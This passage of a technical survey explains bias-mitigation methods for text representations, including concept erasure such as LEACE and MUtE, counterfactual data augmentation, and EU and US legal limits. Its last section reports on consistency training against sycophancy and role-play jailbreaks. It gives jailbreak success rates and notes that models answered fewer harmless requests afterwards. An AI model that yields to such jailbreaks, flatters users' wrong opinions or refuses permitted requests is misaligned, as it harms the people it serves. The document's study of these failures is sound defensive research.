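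AMSAL can also remove the wrong property. On tweets with equal numbers of positive and negative messages and equal numbers of authors from two racial groups, the guessed labels matched race only 55–59% of the time but matched sentiment 74–76% of the time. The algorithm had found sentiment, the task label, instead of race. Removing it cut sentiment accuracy from 77% to 52%, and the racial gap grew from 0.14 to 0.17.

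Shao and colleagues advise checking the guessed labels against Y, which the developer has, before erasing anything. They also report that the algorithm separates race from sentiment better when the two are split into classes in different proportions. But even with 80% of tweets in one sentiment class, AMSAL lowered the task's macro-F1 score, which weights both classes equally, from 0.66 to 0.49. Always predicting the larger class would score 0.44.

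A successor, H-SAL, replaces the labels with text that people wrote about themselves. Shao, Zhao and colleagues encode each Stack Exchange user's profile as a vector, then remove the 50 directions in the representation of the user's answer that vary most with that vector. A classifier then predicts whether readers found the answer helpful. On Stack Overflow, the programming site, H-SAL reduced the gap between countries from 11.5 to 2.0 points, while the label-based version reduced it to 3.4. However, H-SAL lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, compared with 0.6 for the label-based version, and increased the gender gap from 0.3 to 1.5 points.

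The comparison somewhat favours H-SAL because the label-based version removed far fewer directions. H-SAL also removes whatever profiles reveal, including expertise that may legitimately predict a helpful answer.

### Training without attribute labels

Some methods try to improve accuracy for the worst-off group without knowing who belongs to it. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains a classifier, gives more weight to the examples the classifier got wrong, and trains again. Those examples should mostly be people who don't fit the correlation between gender and profession, such as female surgeons.

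Methods described as working without attribute labels often still need them at some stage. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) counts JTT among the methods that need attribute labels on validation data. In its comparisons, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the version of each model with the best worst-group accuracy, so even methods that train without attribute labels depend on them for this final choice.

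Attribute labels may not always be necessary. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports a method that uses none in training or validation. The method was competitive with deep feature reweighting, which retrains a model's last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from each group, and beat it on one text dataset, MultiNLI.

The most consistent method in Delzer and Bender's study, counterfactual knowledge distillation, needed no attribute labels. It edits images until the classifier changes its prediction, has an expert check whether the correct answer has changed too, and adds the images where it hasn't to the training data. In one test on blond hair, where gender was the spurious attribute, it raised worst-group accuracy from 40.6% to 67.9%. But Delzer and Bender used a second model in place of the expert. They had trained that model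 on data with equal numbers in every group, which they could build only because they knew the attribute.

All of these methods are designed for accurate predictions in every group, but a probe may still be able to recover the attribute from the representation.

### What the law allows

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act by adding Article 4a, which permits the processing of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 10(5), which the amendment deleted, had given this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to organisations that use such systems, and to the providers and users of other AI systems and models.

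The permission is exceptional and applies only where the processing is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The organisation must restrict access and re-use, apply strong security measures such as pseudonymisation, keep the data from other parties, and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a already applies, although the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment start only on 2 December 2027.

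These conditions suit a fitted eraser or invariance training, since the developer can delete the labels after fitting. A per-instance intervention that needs the race of every future applicant is much harder to reconcile with them. The special categories that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* lists from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) include racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not gender, so gender labels fall under the GDPR's ordinary rules for personal data.

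In the United States, the law mainly restricts how the attribute is used in individual decisions. Lamy and colleagues assume that a classifier may use the attribute in training but not when it makes a prediction, and call this a common legal restriction. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended in 1991, forbids employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A per-instance edit that changes an applicant's score according to their recorded gender is close to what Title VII forbids. A fitted eraser avoids this problem because it does not use the applicant's own label, but that does not by itself make a hiring system lawful.

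## Editing each representation with its known attribute value

The true value of the attribute is sometimes known for every input, as it might be in a labelled research dataset or a hospital's own records. In that case, the simplest per-instance edit takes each vector, subtracts its group's average and adds the overall average. This edit is called Oracle LEACE, and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes it in detail on its blog.

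### The smallest edit that equalises the averages

Oracle LEACE has three steps:

1. Regress X on Z, so that the label predicts the vector. (A probe does the reverse.) When Z is a category, the prediction for each person is their group's average vector.
2. Subtract the prediction from the vector. This leaves the residual, the part that Z doesn't explain.
3. Add the overall average to every residual, so that the edit does not shift the data as a whole.

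For an attribute with two values, coded 0 and 1, let d be the average vector of group 1 minus that of group 0. The three steps then reduce to one line:

X′ = X + (P(Z = 1) − Z)d

If women are group 1 and make up 20% of the dataset, each woman's vector moves by −0.8d and each man's by +0.2d. In a balanced dataset, each group moves by half of d toward the other, so their means meet halfway. Everyone in a group moves by the same amount, so the distance between any two women stays the same.

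No smaller edit brings the covariance to zero. To see why, let C be the change that an edit makes to one coordinate. Then C = a + b(Z − P(Z = 1)) + N for some constants a and b, where the remainder N averages zero and is uncorrelated with Z. The average of C² is therefore a² + b²Var(Z) + Var(N).

The covariance between X and Z is d × Var(Z), so the edit cancels it only if b = −d. The constant a and the remainder N don't affect the covariance and only make the edit larger. Setting both to zero leaves (P(Z = 1) − Z)d, which is Oracle LEACE. This holds for each coordinate separately, so the same edit is the smallest whatever weight each coordinate gets.

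For an attribute with several values, Z is a vector of indicators, one for each group, and the formula is X′ = X + Σ_XZ Σ_ZZ⁺(E[Z] − Z). Σ_XZ contains the covariances between X and the indicators, and Σ_ZZ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the indicators' covariance matrix. The edit still replaces each group's average with the overall average.

### How the edit can reveal the attribute

Oracle LEACE uses Z to compute X′, so X′ can contain information about Z that X did not. Suppose X is either 0 or 1, and Z labels two equally large groups, 0 and 1. X is 1 for half of group 0 and three quarters of group 1. The best guess of Z from X is group 1 when X is 1 and group 0 when X is 0, which is right 62.5% of the time.

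The averages are 0.5 and 0.75, so d is 0.25. The edit adds 0.125 to everyone in group 0 and subtracts 0.125 from everyone in group 1.

| Group | X = 0 becomes | X = 1 becomes | Average after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 1.125 | 0.625 |
| 1 | −0.125 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The two groups now have the same average, but they no longer share any value, so each of the four values identifies a person's group. The edit raises the information X contains about Z from about 0.05 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for two groups of equal size.

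The edited numbers still satisfy linear guardedness, which limits how well a linear predictor can do on convex losses but doesn't limit its accuracy. The rule "group 0 if above 1, otherwise group 1" is right for half of group 0 and all of group 1, or 75% overall. A single threshold is therefore more accurate now than the best possible guess was before the edit.

The same thing happened in EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, where a deep network trained from scratch on data edited with Oracle LEACE often recovered the attribute better than one trained on the original data. EleutherAI therefore advises against training deep networks on such data and suggests using the method only on frozen models, whose weights no longer change. A frozen model learned to process unedited vectors and cannot adapt to the traces that the edit leaves.

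Medical researchers have long used the same edit under the name confound regression. In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) tested it on ten public datasets. In their most extreme test, they regressed the label out of every feature and then tried to predict that label from the residuals, which amounts to running a probe for Z after Oracle LEACE. Logistic regression, a linear method, got worse, as intended. But decision trees improved on eight of the ten datasets, and random forests and small neural networks improved on seven.

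On a dataset of bank customers, editing the features raised a decision tree's score from 0.75 to 0.98, even though the edited features had a median correlation of 0.99 with the originals. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The edit might have uncovered a genuine signal that something else had masked. To test this, Hamdan and colleagues shuffled each feature among the customers before editing, which destroyed any relation to the label. The edit still raised the score, from 0.48 to 0.99.

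In another test, a decision tree predicted heart disease from two yes-or-no features. The edit turned each feature's two values into four, as in the example above. The tree shrank from 117 nodes to 5, and its score rose from 0.74 to 0.99.

A network's representations have continuous coordinates, so such an exact lookup is unlikely, but they can also leak information about the removed attribute. Hamdan and colleagues simulated features unrelated to the variable they removed. Nothing leaked when the features followed a bell curve, but with 100 skewed features, a random forest could explain 23% of the variation in the removed variable. The leakage grew with the number of features, and BERT's vectors have many more than 100, with 768 coordinates.

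The leakage also appeared in a realistic medical task. Hamdan and colleagues trained a random forest to diagnose attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from the speech of 126 people, and treated depression as the attribute to remove. The model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.91 after the edit, and it was 0.84 even with shuffled features. Depression scores correlated with ADHD in this sample, so the model could apparently diagnose ADHD from traces of depression that the edit left in the data.

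This makes Oracle LEACE a poor choice for the hospitals that want to share X-ray vectors without revealing who had a chest tube. The recipients can train any model on the vectors, and if they know the chest-tube status of some patients, they may be able to recover it for the others.

### Matching the covariance as well as the average

Equal averages leave any difference in spread untouched. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Surgery*, derive two edits that move one group onto the other, for example men onto women, and leave the second group alone. The first, mean matching, adds the difference between the averages, μ_W − μ_M, to each man's vector. The second also matches the covariance matrices Σ_M and Σ_W, which record how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together:

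X′ = μ_W + A(X − μ_M), where A = Σ_M^(−1/2) (Σ_M^(1/2) Σ_W Σ_M^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ_M^(−1/2)

With a single coordinate, A is the women's standard deviation divided by the men's. Suppose men average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, and women average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. Then A is 0.5, and a man at 7 moves to 1 + 0.5 × (7 − 3) = 3. He was two standard deviations above the men's mean and is now two above the women's mean.

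Among affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) that match both the average and the covariance, this one changes the vectors least. If both groups follow bell curves, it is also the optimal transport map, which turns one distribution into the other while moving the vectors the smallest average squared distance. The two distributions then become identical, whereas with other shapes, differences beyond the covariance can remain. Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, prove that equal averages and covariances protect against predictors that use squares and products of coordinates, just as equal averages protect against linear predictors.

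Singh and colleagues tested both edits on Bias in Bios. They predicted each person's gender from the vector with a small neural network instead of using the true gender. The network was correct for 96.8% of the validation biographies, and they edited the vectors of everyone it classified as a man. They then trained a new logistic regression to predict profession from the edited vectors.

| Vectors | Edit | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
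|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 79.9% | 0.155 |
| BERT | LEACE | 79.7% | 0.137 |
| BERT | Mean | 79.7% | 0.141 |
| BERT | Mean and covariance | 78.5% | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | None | 67.6% | 0.168 |
| GPT-2 | LEACE | 67.0% | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | Mean | 67.0% | 0.094 |
| GPT-2 | Mean and covariance | 66.0% | 0.070 |
| Llama 2 | None | 78.6% | 0.143 |
| Llama 2 | LEACE | 79.5% | 0.133 |
| Llama 2 | Mean | 79.7% | 0.139 |
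| Llama 2 | Mean and covariance | 78.3% | 0.085 |

Mean matching does about as well as LEACE, which is unsurprising since both equalise the averages. Matching the covariance as well reduces the gap further in all three models and lowers accuracy by at most 1.6 points compared with no edit. One likely reason is that a classifier picks the profession with the highest score. If men's and women's scores for "surgeon" have the same average but men's vary more, more men will score high enough to be classified as surgeons.

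Matching the covariance also makes representations less likely to cluster by gender. Singh and colleagues prove that, after this edit, the representations of two people of the same gender are on average as far apart as those of a man and a woman. About 52% of each biography's 128 nearest neighbours then shared its gender, roughly the rate expected by chance.

In another experiment, they removed dialect from vectors of tweets while varying how strongly African-American English correlated with positive sentiment. Without an edit, the true-positive-rate gap grew with that correlation. With either edit, it did not. Accuracy after the edit was 75.1% when dialect was unrelated to sentiment, but 63.5% when 95% of the tweets in African-American English were positive.

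When covariance matching uses true labels, it can backfire just as Oracle LEACE does. Quirke and Belrose tested a version called QLEACE, which moves every group to a common average and covariance, chosen to keep the edits small. Their attribute was the kind of object in a photo, such as a ship. They measured how hard the objects were to learn from the edited images, using a score that adds up a network's errors as its training set grows. A simple feedforward network found the objects harder to learn, and its score rose from 7.14 to 11.41. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, the score fell from 5.09 to 1.67, so the edit had made the objects much easier to recognise.

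Quirke and Belrose attribute this to the limited range of pixel values. The possible images fill a cube, and each class's edit stretches that cube into a different slanted box, so a capable network can learn which box an image came from. In some networks, the loss stayed high for about 16 passes through the data and then dropped sharply, so a researcher who stopped training early would have thought the erasure had worked.

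### Giving both groups the same distribution

MUtE, which Saillenfest published in September 2026, is designed to make the vectors fully independent of gender. It maps the men's and women's vectors to one shared distribution and is meant to keep everything else they contain.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that an edited representation X′ that is fully independent of Z can retain at most H(X | Z) bits about X, the information left in X once Z is known. An edit reaches this limit only if X can be recovered exactly from X′ and Z together. The edit must therefore be reversible within each group, so two men with different original representations must still have different representations after the edit.

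Because of this requirement, the best edit depends on the label. Suppose any vector could belong to either a man or a woman, and a single function edits every vector without using the label. If the function is reversible among men, it must be reversible for every vector, since a man could have any of them. But then anyone could undo the edit without knowing the label, recover X, and predict gender as well as before. An edit that removes gender and keeps everything else must therefore sometimes map a man and a woman with the same vector to different vectors.

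If a representation is a single number that averages +1 for men and −1 for women, with the same spread, subtracting 1 from the men's values and adding 1 to the women's makes the two distributions identical. A value of 0 then becomes −1 for a man and +1 for a woman.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* avoids the problem by assuming that no vector can belong to both groups, so each vector reveals its label. Saillenfest lets the groups overlap, but the theory still assumes a classifier that predicts Z without error. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use an encoder that edits X without the label and a decoder that reconstructs X with the label. They prove that perfect reconstruction and perfect independence together keep as much information as possible. But they model X as a one-to-one function of Z and everything else, so X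 again reveals Z exactly.

In practice, MUtE fits its map as follows:

1. Rotate all the vectors so that the axes line up with the directions in which one group varies most. The groups take turns from one round to the next.
2. Within each group, reshape every coordinate so that it follows a standard bell curve. A man at the men's 90th percentile moves to the 90th percentile of the bell curve, and a woman at the women's 90th percentile moves to the same place.
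3. Repeat until a probe on validation data does no better than guessing the more common gender. This took 70 rounds on Bias in Bios.

The first reshaping moves each group's median to zero, so most of the edit is a shift much like Oracle LEACE's. The later rounds correct the remaining differences in shape. Every step is reversible, so MUtE can also produce a counterpart of the opposite gender. For a man's vector, it applies the men's steps and then reverses the women's steps. Developers can use these counterparts as extra training data or decode them into text.

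### What happens when the label is a guess

MUtE uses a classifier to choose the steps for each new input, so a wrong prediction moves the vector the wrong way. In the example with averages of +1 and −1, a classifier might label everyone above 0 a man. The vector for a man at −0.5 should move down to −1.5, but the classifier labels him a woman, so it moves up to +0.5.

If each group has a standard deviation of 1, this classifier is wrong about 16% of people. After the edit, the men average +0.32 and the women −0.32, so about a third of the original difference remains. More generally, if a shift is fitted with true labels and the classifier misclassifies a fraction e of each group, a fraction 2e of the difference in averages remains. For a classifier that is right 96.8% of the time, like the one Singh and colleagues used, about 6% of the difference remains.

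Saillenfest observed these errors in simulated two-dimensional data. Before editing, probes predicted the attribute with 94% accuracy where the groups barely overlapped and 81% where they overlapped more. After editing, accuracy fell to chance in both cases, but the misclassified points formed visible artefacts, and their counterparts lay in roughly the opposite direction from where they should have been. MUtE prevents extreme distortions by never treating any value as impossible for a group, but it cannot correct the direction.

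The misclassified people are those whose vectors most resemble the other gender's. In biographies, they may include people in professions dominated by the other gender, for whom a biased profession classifier is already least accurate.

One advantage of guessing Z is that, unlike with Oracle LEACE, X′ can't contain more information about Z than X did. The guess is computed from X, so X′ depends on X alone. In the example with values of 0 and 1, the classifier would assign everyone at 1 to group 1 and everyone at 0 to group 0. The edited values would be 0.875 and 0.125, and the best guess of Z would still be right 62.5% of the time.

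### MUtE's results on biographies and tweets

Saillenfest compared MUtE with FaRM and KRaM, two earlier methods that train a neural network to erase the attribute, on Bias in Bios and DIAL. DIAL is a set of tweets labelled as happy or sad, and its attribute is race, inferred from dialect. The last column shows the difference in how often the classifier assigns each task label to the two groups, summed over all labels. Under demographic parity, this sum is zero.

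| Data | Method | Task accuracy | True-positive-rate gap | Difference in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | None | 80.0% | 0.164 | 0.572 |
| Bias in Bios | FaRM | 55.4% | 0.082 | 0.314 |
| Bias in Bios | KRaM | 51.2% | 0.056 | 0.285 |
| Bias in Bios | MUtE | 70.2% | 0.091 | 0.391 |
| DIAL | None | 75.8% | 0.156 | 0.269 |
| DIAL | FaRM | 73.3% | 0.079 | 0.061 |
| DIAL | KRaM | 73.1% | 0.084 | 0.006 |
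| DIAL | MUtE | 71.0% | 0.094 | 0.086 |

On the biographies, FaRM leaves a slightly smaller gap than MUtE, but both FaRM and KRaM lose far more accuracy. On the tweets, both earlier methods beat MUtE on every measure. The tweet dataset, DIAL, has equal numbers of each race and each sentiment, so the accuracy loss there can't come from a correlation between the attribute and the task.

After MUtE, a probe predicted gender from the edited biography vectors with 53.2% accuracy, about the same as always guessing the more common gender. But the difference of 0.391 in the table's last column means that someone who saw only the predicted professions, and knew how often men and women received each one, could guess gender correctly about 60% of the time in a balanced group. Those predictions were computed from the edited vectors and can't contain more information about gender than the vectors do,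 so the vectors still contained gender information that the probe missed.

The simpler covariance matching of Singh and colleagues left nearly the same gap on BERT vectors (0.093) and lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Saillenfest predicted professions with a neural network, which can use nonlinear traces of gender that logistic regression misses. Still, a developer who plans to use a linear classifier has little reason to accept MUtE's larger loss of accuracy.

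MUtE preserved the meaning of individual words better than FaRM and KRaM did. After MUtE removed gender from a set of word vectors, the similarities between the vectors correlated at 0.71 with human ratings, compared with 0.70 before the edit. The correlation fell to 0.53 with FaRM and 0.33 with KRaM.

To avoid running 70 rounds on every new input, Saillenfest trained a small network to imitate the whole map. The network edited the 98,000 test biographies in 2.1 seconds instead of 18.7, with similar accuracy and a similar gap.

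### Turning edited vectors back into text

Decoding an edited vector into text shows what the edit changed. Saillenfest took 628 short biographies, used their true gender labels to compute opposite-gender counterparts of their vectors, and decoded these with a model trained to reconstruct text from vectors. The table gives the share of pronouns and titles in the decoded text that had the intended gender, and the text's BLEU score (word overlap, out of 100) against the original biography with its gender words swapped.

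| Vector that was decoded | Words with the intended gender | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Biography with its gender words swapped | 98% | 78.7 |
| Mean matching | 46% | 61.0 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 65% | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 85% | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 92% | 31.2 |

The two simpler edits often changed too little. For a man with a degree in mathematics education, covariance matching produced a sentence that began "He received her BA". MUtE changed both pronouns, but it also changed his college's location from Pennsylvania to South Carolina and listed his doctorate as coming from an "Eric University" that the original never mentioned.

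Saillenfest argues that the simpler edits overlap more with the original because they barely intervene. That explains part of the difference, but the vectors in the first row carry the intended gender almost every time and still preserve most of the wording. MUtE's low overlap therefore reflects changes to facts that have nothing to do with gender. If someone uses these vectors to test how a classifier would treat the same person as the other gender, a changed prediction might be due to the new university.

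## Training on pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute

Editing each representation requires the attribute value, or a guess at it, for every new input. A developer can avoid this by making the edits only during training. For each training input, the developer makes a copy with the attribute switched and gives it the same task label. Researchers call this counterfactual data augmentation. For example, a surgeon's biography that says "she" gets a copy that says "he", and both keep the label "surgeon". The trained model can then classify new biographies without edits or gender labels.

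*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train with the copies: training on the copies alone, training on originals and copies together, and replacing a random share of the originals with their copies, which keeps the dataset the same size.

### The loss for one biography

Augmentation breaks the correlation between the swapped words and the task label. In the earlier invented dataset, 450 of the 500 surgeons and 50 of the 500 nurses were men. After the developer adds a swapped copy of every biography, each profession has 500 biographies with "he" and 500 with "she", so the pronoun no longer helps predict the profession.

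The developer can also penalise any difference between the model's outputs for the two versions. For a biography x, its copy x′ and the label y, the combined loss is:

L = ½[−ln p(y | x) − ln p(y | x′)] + λ‖p(x) − p(x′)‖²

Here p(x) is the list of probabilities the model assigns to the professions, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Setting λ to 0 gives plain augmentation.

Suppose the biography reads "She repairs heart valves at a hospital in Leeds", and the model chooses between surgeon and nurse. It gives "surgeon" a probability of 0.5 for the original and 0.8 for the copy with "he". The first term is (0.693 + 0.223)/2, or 0.458. The two predictions differ by 0.3 for each profession, so the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. With λ = 1, the loss is 0.638.

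A model that gave "surgeon" a probability of 0.632 for both versions would have the same first term, 0.458, and no penalty. Under plain augmentation, the two models have the same loss on this biography. With the penalty added, the model that treats both versions alike has the lower loss.

The penalty can compare the encoder's vectors for x and x′ instead of the predictions. An encoder that gave every input the same vector would reduce that penalty to zero, so the developer has to keep the first term and avoid making λ too large. The penalty doesn't use the task label, so it also works on unlabelled text. Other penalties compare whole groups and don't need pairs.

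With either method, the model learns to ignore only what differs within the pairs. Suppose one in five of the women in the invented dataset, 90 nurses and 10 surgeons, attended Smith College, a women's college in Massachusetts. Swapping pronouns doesn't remove the college, so after augmentation it appears in 180 nurses' biographies and 20 surgeons' biographies, which is still a ratio of nine to one.

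### Swapping words by rule

The easiest way to make pairs is to swap words using a list of matching terms, such as "he" and "she" or "bride" and "groom". The swaps must account for grammar, because "her" can become "his" or "him". Simple rules can also leave names unchanged, so a biography of Barry can end up with "she" throughout, and they can produce false sentences such as "The man is pregnant".

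These errors are common in real text. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) swapped words in a sample of news, web pages and Wikipedia. They compared plain rules with a stricter version in which a language model usually picks the new word and then checks the result for grammar and facts. One person then judged 100 sentences for each attribute.

| Attribute | Correct decisions, plain rules | Correct decisions, with checks | Sentences changed, plain rules | Sentences changed, with checks |
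|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 40% | 77% | 38% | 16% |
| Age | 23% | 78% | 34% | 2% |
| Religion | 6% | 46% | 30% | 6% |

The stricter version scores better partly because leaving a sentence unchanged can also count as a correct decision. Gender is the easiest attribute to change because English sentences often contain a pronoun that has nothing to do with their topic. Writers seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to their point. Görge and colleagues even gave the language model "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as an example of a good replacement for a sentence about a Buddhist monk.

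The stricter version also skips any sentence that contains a year or a word about politics or history, because a swap there could make a true statement false. In biographies, this rule would exclude many sentences that give the date of a degree or a job.

The same problem occurs in tables, where changing "female" to "male" in a census record can leave "wife" in another column. *TabChange* (Dahal, Lei and colleagues, 2026) flips the attribute alone only when it is weakly related to the other columns. Otherwise, it trains an encoder to remove the attribute from the record's vector, and a decoder then rebuilds the record with the new value. In 8 of 11 tests, this produced more records that were both plausible and close to the original than two other generators did. However, if the decoder also changes a person's income, a model trained on the pair learns to ignore that difference too.

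### Rewriting by people and by language models

People can change a name, a college and a pronoun together, but they are slow. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) cite an estimate that researchers take 17 to 50 hours to make 1,000 careful edits. At that rate, editing the 397,340 biographies in Bias in Bios would take roughly 7,000 to 20,000 hours.

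The best-known human-edited datasets are therefore small, and they serve a different purpose. *PairCFR* (2024) uses two of them, one of 2,440 film reviews with one revision each and the other of 2,266 sentence pairs with four revisions each. The editors changed the text just enough to change the task label, for example from positive to negative. Such pairs teach a model which words should affect its answer, while pairs that differ in gender but share a label teach it which words to ignore.

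Language models can rewrite text at scale. Parihar and colleagues swap the gender words and then ask Llama 3 to rephrase the sentence with more context. They discard the 30% of rewrites whose meaning is most uncertain by the estimate of the smaller model they want to train.

They did this because training on plain swaps had made the smaller models worse at processing language. On a test that offers a sensible and a meaningless way to complete a text, BERT chose the sensible one 79.9% of the time before training, 68.4% after training on plain swaps and 78.7% after training on the rewritten ones. The rate at which it chose stereotyped completions fell only from 60.0% to 58.6% with plain swaps and 57.8% with rewritten ones, where 50% would be neutral. On Bias in Bios, training on either kind of copy worked about equally well.

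Richer copies can also do worse than pronoun swaps. *LLM-Guided Synthetic Augmentation (LGSA) for Mitigating Bias in AI Systems* (2025) reports a small experiment on the gap between a classifier's accuracy for men and for women. Copies written by a language model reduced the gap from 7.2 points to 1.9, while pronoun swaps left a gap of 0.7. Freely written text may differ from the original in more than gender, and the pair then isolates gender less well.

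A developer can check for such differences by deleting the attribute from each version and comparing what remains. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this check to 9,450 prompts in 1,890 groups. The prompts within each group share a gender and age but differ in race. In 91.5% of the groups, the prompts still differed after the deletion. A model that answers these prompts differently may be reacting to the wording instead of the race.

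### Decoding edited vectors into text

Another way to reach indirect signs of gender is to edit the representation and turn it back into text. Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2024), in *Intervention Lens*, do this in four steps:

1. Encode the biography as a vector.
2. Edit the vector, either with LEACE or by matching the other gender's average and covariance, as Singh and colleagues do. A stronger version then pushes the vector further along the line between the two groups' averages.
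3. Let a language model guess a text from the edited vector.
4. Encode the guess, compare its vector with the edited one, and let a second language model correct the text. Repeat this step 20 times.

The new texts usually convey the intended gender. After covariance matching, human raters judged 86% of the men's biographies to be about women, up from 10% before the edit. They judged 82% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 3%, though they found these harder to read than the originals.

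The edits also changed career details in the biographies. One original biography describes Barry Wax, a Florida lawyer, without naming a speciality. Covariance matching produced a "Ms. Wax" who practises employment, property, bankruptcy and family law. The stronger push produced a "Ms. Barry" who handles only family law, including child custody. Across the dataset, edits from male to female often replaced doctors' title "Dr." with "Ms", while "developer" became more common in edits from female to male.

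Avitan and colleagues then trained profession classifiers on the original biographies together with the decoded copies.

| Training texts | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.4% | 0.143 |
| Originals with gender words deleted | 85.3% | 0.112 |
| Unedited vectors decoded into text, no originals | 81.5% | 0.137 |
| Originals and LEACE copies | 86.6% | 0.130 |
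| Originals and covariance-matched copies | 86.1% | 0.121 |
| Originals and copies with the stronger push | 85.8% | 0.106 |

The most stereotyped copies reduced the gap most. They describe the same person poorly, but they may be useful training examples because they attach unfamiliar details to each profession, which a word swap can't do.

The advantage over simpler methods is small. Deleting the gender words achieved most of the reduction without any decoding. The comparison also lacks a classifier trained on the originals plus unedited decoded copies, so some of the effect may come from having twice as much text.

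### Adding vectors instead of text

Developers who only need training data can skip decoding and add edited vectors to the training set, such as the opposite-gender counterparts that MUtE produces. Saillenfest trained classifiers on 50,000 original vectors and their 50,000 counterparts, using biographies from Bias in Bios and tweets from DIAL, where the attribute is race.

| Added copies | Accuracy, biographies | Gap, biographies | Accuracy, tweets | Gap, tweets |
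|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 0.171 | 75.8% | 0.155 |
| Mean matching | 73.9% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.154 |
| Mean and covariance matching | 73.3% | 0.099 | 75.5% | 0.144 |
| MUtE, true attribute labels | 75.6% | 0.099 | 75.3% | 0.114 |
| MUtE, guessed attribute labels | 76.1% | 0.105 | 75.6% | 0.109 |

On the biographies, MUtE's copies reduced the gap about as much as covariance matching did and lowered accuracy less. On the tweets, where the simpler copies had little effect, MUtE's copies reduced the gap by more than a quarter and barely changed accuracy.

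For the last row, Saillenfest fitted MUtE on one set of people with known gender or race and used it to make copies for a second set with known task labels. The result was nearly the same as with true labels. A developer could therefore use a small research sample for the attribute and a separate dataset for the task, without having both labels for the same person.

Augmentation also preserved more accuracy on the biographies than erasing gender with MUtE, which lowered accuracy by about ten points but left a slightly smaller gap. This is partly because augmentation leaves the representations unchanged. A probe could still recover gender from them as easily as before, so augmentation doesn't help a hospital that wants to share vectors privately.

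### Comparing with ordinary extra training

Augmented data differ from the original data in both size and content, so a fair test has to separate the two. Huang and colleagues controlled for size in natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They trained a language model on 8,300 examples, 1,700 of them originals and the rest human edits, and compared it with the same model trained on 8,300 unedited examples.

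On text from new sources, adding edited examples to the 1,700 originals improved performance, but adding ordinary examples improved it just as much. On one test, which appends "and false is not true" to each sentence, the model trained with edited examples did worse than the other two. Edited examples also repeat most of their wording. They contained only about 70% as many different four-word sequences as the ordinary examples.

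*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) supports that explanation. Its looser, machine-written revisions improved sentiment classification on new kinds of text more than minimal edits did, as long as the revisions stayed fairly close to the originals. Both studies used edits that change the task label, and neither measured bias, so they provide only indirect evidence about gender. They do show why a comparison needs a control with the same number of ordinary examples.

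Görge and colleagues included such a control for gender. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on text with checked swaps and another on a similar amount of unchanged text. On a benchmark built from Reddit comments, where 0 means no bias, the original model scored −4.75. Both copies scored closer to 0, but the one trained on unchanged text (−1.16) did better than the one trained on swaps (−1.55).

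Their own test gave a clearer effect. The models completed sentences such as "The nurse is a", and Görge and colleagues compared how often the completions used male and female words. Their scores convert to these shares:

| Model | Male share, stereotypically male jobs | Female share, stereotypically female jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 71% |
| Trained on unchanged text | 80% | 60% |
| Trained on checked swaps | 53% | 74% |

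The swaps nearly balanced the male jobs but left the female jobs more skewed than ordinary training did, probably because men outnumbered women in the text and so the procedure turned only male words into female ones. Swapping in both directions, or keeping each original beside its copy, would avoid this. Görge and colleagues had also deleted 13,452 strongly stereotyped sentences, so the swaps may not account for all of the change.

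### Matching a language model's answers across prompts

Consistency training applies the paired penalty to chatbots. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) pair a clean prompt with a version that has an irrelevant addition, either a user's wrong opinion about the answer or a role-playing story meant to make the model answer a dangerous request.

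They tested two methods. In output matching, the model first answers the clean prompt, and training then teaches it to give that same answer to the altered prompt. No person has to write a correct answer. In activation matching, training moves the model's internal vectors for the altered prompt toward those that the original model computed for the clean one. The loss is the average, over layers l and word positions t, of:

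‖h_{t,l}(altered prompt) − h⁰_{t,l}(clean prompt)‖²

The superscript 0 marks the original model, whose vectors stay fixed as the target. The earlier loss instead moves the vectors for the two versions of the biography toward each other.

Both methods made models about equally resistant to users' wrong opinions, but output matching worked much better against dangerous requests. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, these requests succeeded 5.7% of the time after output matching and 38.1% after activation matching, averaged over two tests. However, the model answered fewer harmless requests after output matching (75.5%) than after activation matching (88.3%).

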